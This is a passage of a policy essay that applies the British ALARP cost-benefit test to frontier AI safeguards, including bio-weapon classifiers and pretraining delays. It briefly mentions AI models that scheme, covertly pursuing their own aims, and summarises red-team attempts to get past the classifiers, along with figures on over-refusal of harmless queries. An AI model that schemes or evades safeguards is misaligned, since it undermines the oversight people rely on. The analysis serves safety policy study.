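Capability thresholds became the usual rule. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, set their own criteria for acceptable risk, but they must define risk levels at least partly by what a model can do and allow a safety margin. Company frameworks also rely on capabilities. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites Anthropic's AI Safety Levels and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels as examples.

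A capability threshold sets the point at which a company needs stronger protection, whereas ALARP requires the company to consider every further measure, including cheap ones for a model below the threshold. Feakins and colleagues mention training that cut a model's measured rate of scheming, or covertly pursuing its own aims, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. They suggest that the developer might accept the remaining scheming. Under ALARP, the developer would first have to show that reducing the rate further would take grossly disproportionate effort.

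### When the possible harm has no limit

Feakins and colleagues also suggest that ALARP can help with the most extreme risks. If a model has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, they write, the severity of the harm "would appear to be infinite". They say ALARP eases this problem because it allows a developer to deploy the model once further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

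The inequality gives the opposite result. Let p be the amount by which a safeguard lowers the chance of catastrophe, and S the value of the harm. The developer may refuse the safeguard only if

C > k × p × S

If S is infinite, the right-hand side is infinite however small p is, so no finite cost can exceed it and the developer must adopt every safeguard that helps at all. Withholding the model is one such safeguard, and its cost to the developer is finite. The test therefore forbids release unless withholding the model would also increase the chance of some catastrophe, perhaps because the model could have helped stop a pandemic. There is then infinite harm on both sides, and the test gives no answer.

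Feakins and colleagues may have had a less mathematical judgement in mind, in which a developer stops adding safeguards when any further improvement would be tiny. People do reason this way, and British regulators prefer qualitative arguments. But the improvement looks tiny only if the developer considers how much the likelihood of harm falls and ignores how bad the harm would be, and British courts count both. ALARP can help only if someone first sets a limit on the harm or decides which probabilities count.

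At HSE's current value of £2,264,000 per fatal injury, the deaths of 8 billion people come to about £18,000 trillion, which can serve as a limit on the harm. A value based on small individual risks is a poor guide to the end of humanity, and it leaves out future generations. But the total is finite, so the test can still be applied.

| Fall in the chance of extinction | Priced benefit | Spending limit when k is 10 |
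|---|---|---|
| One in a million | £18 billion | £180 billion |
| One in a billion | £18 million | £180 million |
| One in a trillion | £18,000 | £180,000 |

A £50 million safeguard would be compulsory if it lowered the chance of extinction by at least one in 3.6 billion. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a reduction of one in a billion from one in a trillion, so the developer, which has the burden of proof, could hardly ever show that the reduction was too small. It would have to adopt nearly every safeguard, just as if the harm were infinite. The choice of k hardly matters, because changing it from 10 to 1 raises the break-even probability tenfold, while reasonable estimates of p could differ by a factor of thousands.

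A limit on which probabilities count would help more. British law already has a rough version in Lord Hope's exclusion of "trivial or fanciful" risks. A court could treat a purely speculative route to extinction as fanciful, but would be less likely to if many experts took the danger seriously, even if they could not quantify it.

Regulators could instead set a maximum frequency, as they do for chemical spills into rivers. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly likelihood of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the country and industry. If the limit became stricter in proportion to the number of deaths, even the most lenient of these figures would allow extinction only once in 8 trillion years. No developer could show that it met this limit. Regulators would need to limit something that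 people can test, such as a model's capabilities, and accept that it is only loosely related to the actual risk.

Developers can still compare safeguards without knowing S. If two safeguards against the same catastrophe each cost £10 million, the one that reduces the probability of catastrophe twice as much is better value, whether S is large or infinite. This comparison shows which safeguard to buy first but not when to stop buying more. The cost per millisievert has the same limit in radiation protection. A regulator could set the stopping point by requiring a minimum budget or delay.

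Most harms called catastrophic are much smaller than extinction. Feakins and colleagues quote one definition of billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. At HSE's value, 10,000 deaths come to about £22.6 billion. With a disproportion factor of 10, a £50 million safeguard would be compulsory if it lowered the chance of such a disaster by at least one in 4,500. Experts could usefully argue about whether it does. ALARP is much better suited to these risks than to extinction, provided that the developer does not leave extinction out just because it makes the sums difficult.

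### Who decides what good practice is?

A British duty holder would start from relevant good practice, but Feakins and colleagues say that frontier AI has no equivalent of other industries' established standards, such as ISO 26262 for car electronics. Developers could still use some general methods now, such as keeping a hazard log, which records each danger and who is responsible for dealing with it. They could also start a safety case when they design a model and update it until the model is retired. Feakins and colleagues criticise existing proposals for concentrating on whether to release a finished model. They point out that an aircraft is safe because engineers made careful choices throughout its design, not merely because it did not crash in tests.

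These methods would improve a developer's reasoning but would not determine how strong a particular safeguard has to be. Technical standards are needed for that. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft from the European standards bodies to support the AI Act, is the most advanced European effort. It requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify any acceptable levels. It defines the "state of the art" as what people currently and generally accept as good practice, so a provider using the standard to find out what good practice requires must partly look to what other providers do.

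Outsiders also have limited influence on the drafting. Fraser and Bello y Villarino note that technology industry insiders dominate standards bodies, which have little experience of human rights. The public could comment on the draft, and DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the German comment period as 11 September to 11 November 2026. But to speed up their AI standards, the European bodies have allowed themselves to skip the final vote if the consultation goes well. In that case they will address the comments only in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A weak first edition could then become the accepted standard before anyone has addressed the objections to it.

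Companies could keep the standard low without a secret agreement. Only a few firms build frontier models, so if they all adopt similar, modest safeguards, those become the industry's normal practice. A firm that does more may drop back to the level of the others. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite Google, which responded to competition from OpenAI in early 2023 by announcing that it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to accept from AI. Each firm's decision may make commercial sense, but together these decisions lower the standard that regulators apply to all the firms.

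The way companies measure risk can have the same effect. Suppose three firms each plan to release a model that would give a terrorist all the help AI could provide. Each firm can argue that its release adds no risk because the terrorist could use one of the other two models. All three then release their models, and nobody takes responsibility for the danger they create together. Koessler and colleagues warn about this reasoning, in which each company is reckless partly because it expects its competitors to be. A regulator could prevent it by making each firm assess its model as if the others had not released theirs.

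A low standard would also protect companies in court. An AI company that followed a weak but official code could argue, like the knitting factory's owner in *Baker*, that it had kept to the limit accepted at the time. Critics of nuclear regulation see the opposite problem, in which safety requirements keep getting stricter.

ALARP offers some protection, because a duty holder with new technology has to look beyond good practice and, under ONR's approach, justify each step down from the safest option. This would stop AI companies from relying on one another's habits only if a regulator had the expertise to challenge their justifications. The regulator would also have to decide for itself which practices to recognise as good practice. It could evaluate the strongest safeguard any firm uses and, if it works at a reasonable cost, expect the other firms to match it.

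## Two AI safeguards put through the test

A regulator that wanted to apply the test to frontier AI could start with two safeguards that developers already use: classifiers that block help with biological weapons, and delays before training a stronger model, which give security and safety work time to catch up. Developers know roughly what classifiers cost, but nobody knows how much either safeguard lowers the chance of a disaster, so any calculation has to use assumed figures.

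### What classifiers cost and what they block

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses separate systems called Constitutional Classifiers to check exchanges for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model and increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

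A later version needs much less computing because it works in two stages. The first stage, a check on the model's internal activity that takes very little computing, screens all traffic and sends about 5.5 per cent of it to a larger classifier. Anthropic puts the extra computing at about 1 per cent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that this version, run in the background on a month of real traffic, would have refused 0.05 per cent of queries. That figure includes dangerous requests, so the share of harmless queries refused is no higher and probably lower.

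For a developer that spends £5 billion a year running its models, the first version would cost about £1.2 billion a year and the later one £50 million. If users sent 100 billion queries a year, the later version would refuse 50 million of them.

Cunningham and colleagues had testers spend about 1,700 hours trying to get past the classifiers. In 198,000 attempts, the testers found one serious weakness, meaning a method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. No method got detailed answers to all eight. Testers had found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts on an older system, so the rate fell by almost three-quarters. But at the old rate, testers would still have had about a 12 per cent chance of finding no more than one weakness in the new tests. Also, the tests measure how hard it is to get answers, which is only loosely related to how many attacks the classifiers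 prevent.

Safeguards on newer models have interrupted more harmless work. When Claude Fable 5 detects a risky biology question, the system switches to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced in August that an update had cut these switches by about 85 per cent in testing, mostly to help people with everyday health and educational questions. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model still does not help with virology or toxicology. If the update let through no extra dangerous help, most of the earlier switches had given users a less capable model without protecting anyone.

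### A trial with 153 novices

Classifiers can remove only the risk that a model adds. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps people with little laboratory experience. Over eight weeks, 153 participants attempted tasks that together resemble the steps of producing a virus. Researchers randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models had no safety classifiers, so the trial measured the kind of help that classifiers are meant to block.

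Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6 per cent). This difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have reduced the novices' chance of success by about a quarter, more than doubled it, or had an effect somewhere in between.

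So few participants completed the core tasks that the trial could have missed a large effect. If AI had doubled the odds of completing them, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The participants also did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into one project, as a real attacker would.

The trial cannot show what newer models would do. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case, because models have improved since and people are getting better at using them. The trial also tested only novices, whereas Anthropic judged that Mythos 5, a model it released in 2026, could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. No laboratory trial can show how many people would attempt an attack.

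### The break-even probability

Let H be the value of the harm if an attack happened, and p the amount by which the classifiers lower its yearly chance. The priced benefit is p × H, so the developer may refuse the classifiers only if their yearly cost, C, is more than k × p × H. Rearranging this, the classifiers are compulsory if

p ≥ C/(kH)

If the classifiers cost £100 million a year and an attack would kill 10,000 people, with each death valued at £2 million, then H is £20 billion. The classifiers are compulsory if they lower the yearly chance of the attack by at least one in 200 when k is 1, or one in 2,000 when k is 10. The table shows how the result changes with these assumed inputs.

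| Yearly cost | Deaths | Break-even when k is 1 | Break-even when k is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100 million | 10,000 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 2,000 |
| £10 million | 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| £1 billion | 10,000 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 200 |
| £100 million | 1,000 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 200 |
| £100 million | 1 million | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 200,000 |

The assumed death toll matters as much as the cost, and if it has no upper limit, the break-even probability falls towards zero.

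Experts may find it easier to estimate p in parts. Let q be the yearly chance of the attack if AI gave no help, and r the number by which an unprotected model multiplies that chance. If classifiers remove 90 per cent of the increase, then

p = 0.9 × q × (r − 1)

With the original £100 million cost and 10,000 deaths, the classifiers are compulsory if q is at least as high as these values:

| How much the model multiplies the chance | q when k is 1 | q when k is 10 |
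|---|---|---|
| 1.42, the trial's central estimate | 1 in 76 | 1 in 760 |
| 2.62, the top of its range | 1 in 290 | 1 in 2,900 |
| 10, an imagined newer model | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 16,000 |

This use of the trial is rough, because the trial measured success at laboratory tasks, not attacks. For a mid-2025 model that only novices could misuse, a developer using k = 1 might reasonably argue that such an attack would happen less than once in 76 years without AI. For the imagined newer model with k = 10, the developer would have to show that the attack would happen less than once in 16,000 years, and no one has the evidence for that. If the safeguard cost £50 million a year, the case for refusing it would be weaker still.

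The developer might not need to do the calculation, because a regulator could recognise such filters as relevant good practice. Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI also uses a two-stage filter for biology.

### Whose losses count

Because only the duty holder's own costs count, a developer could not include the time that a scientist wastes on a blocked question, but it could include the cost of computing and the profit it loses when customers leave. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) quotes the founder of one company whose users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions.

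Suppose blocked questions cost users £400 million a year, on top of the developer's £100 million. If everyone's losses counted, the break-even probability with k at 10 would rise from one in 2,000 to one in 400. Lost sales would matter less in this calculation, because rivals would gain much of what the developer lost.

Blocking can also cause deaths if it slows medical research. If the classifiers caused five extra deaths a year by delaying treatments, HSE's approach to new risks would subtract £10 million from the benefit. With k at 10, this has the same effect as adding another £100 million to the cost, and it doubles the break-even probability to one in 1,000.

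The developer can reduce this loss without removing the safeguard for everyone. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is available to all users, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. A developer that refused to run classifiers because of their effect on researchers would first have to explain why such a scheme would not work.

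### What a six-week delay buys

In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, when a model learns from vast amounts of data. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended, and the security of its weights, the numbers anyone would need to copy the model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that no incident prompted the delay. More than 100 staff are also moving to alignment, security and safeguards work.

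The delay alone barely postpones dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled a median postponement of 2 to 3 days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's other research continues while the training run is delayed.

Anthropic is also trying a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model in research to improve later ones. Lifland expects that keeping this up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A developer that only wanted to delay dangerous capabilities should therefore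 consider repeated short waits before it considers a single late start.

The security and alignment work could be worth much more than the 2 to 3 days of postponement. Suppose the delay costs £1 billion and the disaster it might prevent would kill a million people, so H is £2 trillion. With k at 10, the delay is compulsory if it lowers the chance of the disaster by at least one in 20,000. If postponement were the only benefit, each of two and a half days would have to lower the chance by one in 50,000. That is hard to believe, because postponing a disaster by three days doesn't prevent it unless someone uses the time to do so. But if a stolen model had a one-in-1,000 chance of leading to the disaster, the delay could justify its cost by cutting the chance of theft by 5 percentage points.

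Only improvements that depend on waiting should count in favor of a delay. If staff could do the same security work just as well during training, that work would be a reason to move staff but not to delay. Anthropic's order makes sense for security, because nobody can recall a stolen model. For alignment, whether the order makes sense depends on whether the improvements have to be ready when training begins.

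The cost is also uncertain. Anthropic's computers can do other work during the delay, and HSE does not count production as lost if it is only postponed. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the company would use the time to continue training models it had already pretrained. If so, the delay would postpone little work and cost little. Anthropic's shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to a Reuters report described in *AI* (Parekh, 2026). This suggests that investors did not expect a large loss, though they were reacting to the whole essay and not just the delay.

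### Refusing a longer delay

A developer following ONR's approach would start from the safest option, which some critics think is to stop development. Lifland wants AI research and development to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares developers to someone driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop the car, not just slow down.

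Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He argues that AI has great benefits, that authoritarian states must not build it first, and that it can be built safely. A British duty holder could not count the first two reasons as part of its sacrifice. The third is a claim about risk, which the developer would have to support with evidence.

To refuse another six weeks, the developer would need to estimate their cost and show that the remaining work would achieve too little. The figures below are invented. Each six-week period costs £1 billion, the disaster would again kill a million people, and the most useful work comes first.

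| Period | Fall in the chance of disaster | Priced benefit | Cost divided by benefit | Result when k is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First six weeks | 1 in 2,000 | £1 billion | 1 | Required |
| Second six weeks | 1 in 10,000 | £200 million | 5 | Required |
| Third six weeks | 1 in 50,000 | £40 million | 25 | May refuse |

If the developer compares each period with stopping just before it, it can begin training after 12 weeks. But if it compares the whole 18 weeks with no delay, the ratio is only 2.4, and the third period becomes compulsory too. The choice of baseline matters here, as it did at the chemical plant. Judging each period separately makes more sense for a delay, because the developer can decide again every few weeks using what it has learned.

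No developer could defend the probabilities in the table with much confidence. A developer could make a better case for refusing six more weeks by describing which security tests it has passed, which alignment problems remain, and why the extra time would not help with them. Anthropic has said it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. This is close to what the test requires, but Anthropic both sets the standard and judges whether it has met it. The outside evaluators who have begun working inside the company could check its reasons if they had the expertise and the freedom to disagree.

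### Effects without a price

Both calculations leave out several unpriced effects.

| Effect | Classifiers | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Lost trust | An attack that used AI could frighten people for years, while wrongful blocks annoy users | An accident after a rushed start could damage trust, and so could a delay that was only for show |
| Concentration of power | The developer decides who may use the less restricted model | A leading company influences how fast the whole industry moves |
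| Benefits denied to users | Some scientists and patients get weaker help or none | Everyone waits longer for a better model |

Some of these effects count against the safeguards, so raising k to allow for unpriced harm could make the decision worse. Where an effect counts in favour, the developer can calculate a break-even value. For example, the third six-week period has a priced benefit of £40 million and a cost of £1 billion. With k at 10, the developer may refuse it only if the trust and other unpriced things it would protect are worth less than £60 million.

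Concentration of power is harder to assign to one side of the comparison. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race is dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning it and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. A public regulator that decided how long developers must wait, or who could use the unrestricted model, would take some power away from the company.

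The benefits denied to users could outweigh everything else in the calculation. In an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If AI would eventually prevent 10 million deaths a year, and the delay postponed this by two and a half days, about 68,000 more people would die. To prevent more deaths than it caused, the delay would have to lower the chance of a disaster that killed a million people by about one in 15. For a disaster that killed all 8 billion people, a reduction of one in 117,000 would be enough.

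This comparison assumes that the delay holds back cures as much as dangers, which may not be true. But it helps explain why people who agree about the risk of a disaster can disagree about delay. British practice would leave out the 68,000 deaths, as it leaves out the wider benefits of a reactor's electricity. Leaving them out is harder to defend here, because the people who would gain from the cures are the same people a disaster would kill.

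### How competitors respond

A classifier prevents less harm if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. If half the people it stopped used a rival's unprotected model instead, p would be half as large, and a safeguard close to the break-even point would no longer be required. Koessler and colleagues warn about this reasoning.

Competitors affect both the cost and the benefit of a delay. Amodei's essay describes American frontier companies as rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Suppose rivals carry on, so that a six-week delay costs Anthropic £1 billion in lost business and lowers the chance of a million-death disaster by only one in 50,000. The cost is 25 times the benefit, so the company may refuse to delay if k is 10. If the rivals waited too, the cost might fall to £200 million and the delay might lower the risk by one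 in 5,000. The cost would then be half the benefit, and the company would have to delay even if k were 1.

A delay could also increase the risk by letting a less careful company take the lead. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrates this with an 80 per cent chance that things go well if Anthropic leads and moves quickly, and a 60 per cent chance if another company leads. If each is equally likely to lead, the overall chance is 70 per cent. Suppose a delay raised Anthropic's figure to 82 per cent but cut its chance of leading from 50 to 45 per cent. The overall chance would then be 69.9 per cent, so the delay would not reduce the risk.

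Any developer can make this argument, because any developer can believe it is the careful one. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and argues that its efforts to stay ahead also push others to race. If the true figures were 70 per cent for Anthropic and 68 per cent for its rivals, losing a little of its lead would hardly matter, and the same 2-point improvement in safety would easily justify the delay. A regulator should therefore ask the developer for evidence that its rivals are more dangerous.

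Competitors do not always take advantage of a delay. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits that developers would commit not to cross until they can understand and monitor AI better (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*). Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.

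The ALARP duty applies to one duty holder at a time. This suits chemical plants, because making one safer does not make the plant next door more dangerous. An AI developer deciding alone, however, may have good reason to refuse a delay that would be clearly worthwhile if all its rivals had to accept it too. A regulator could address this by assessing the delay for the whole industry and then imposing it on every domestic company at once. It could not bind foreign companies, so the assessment would still have to include their likely response.
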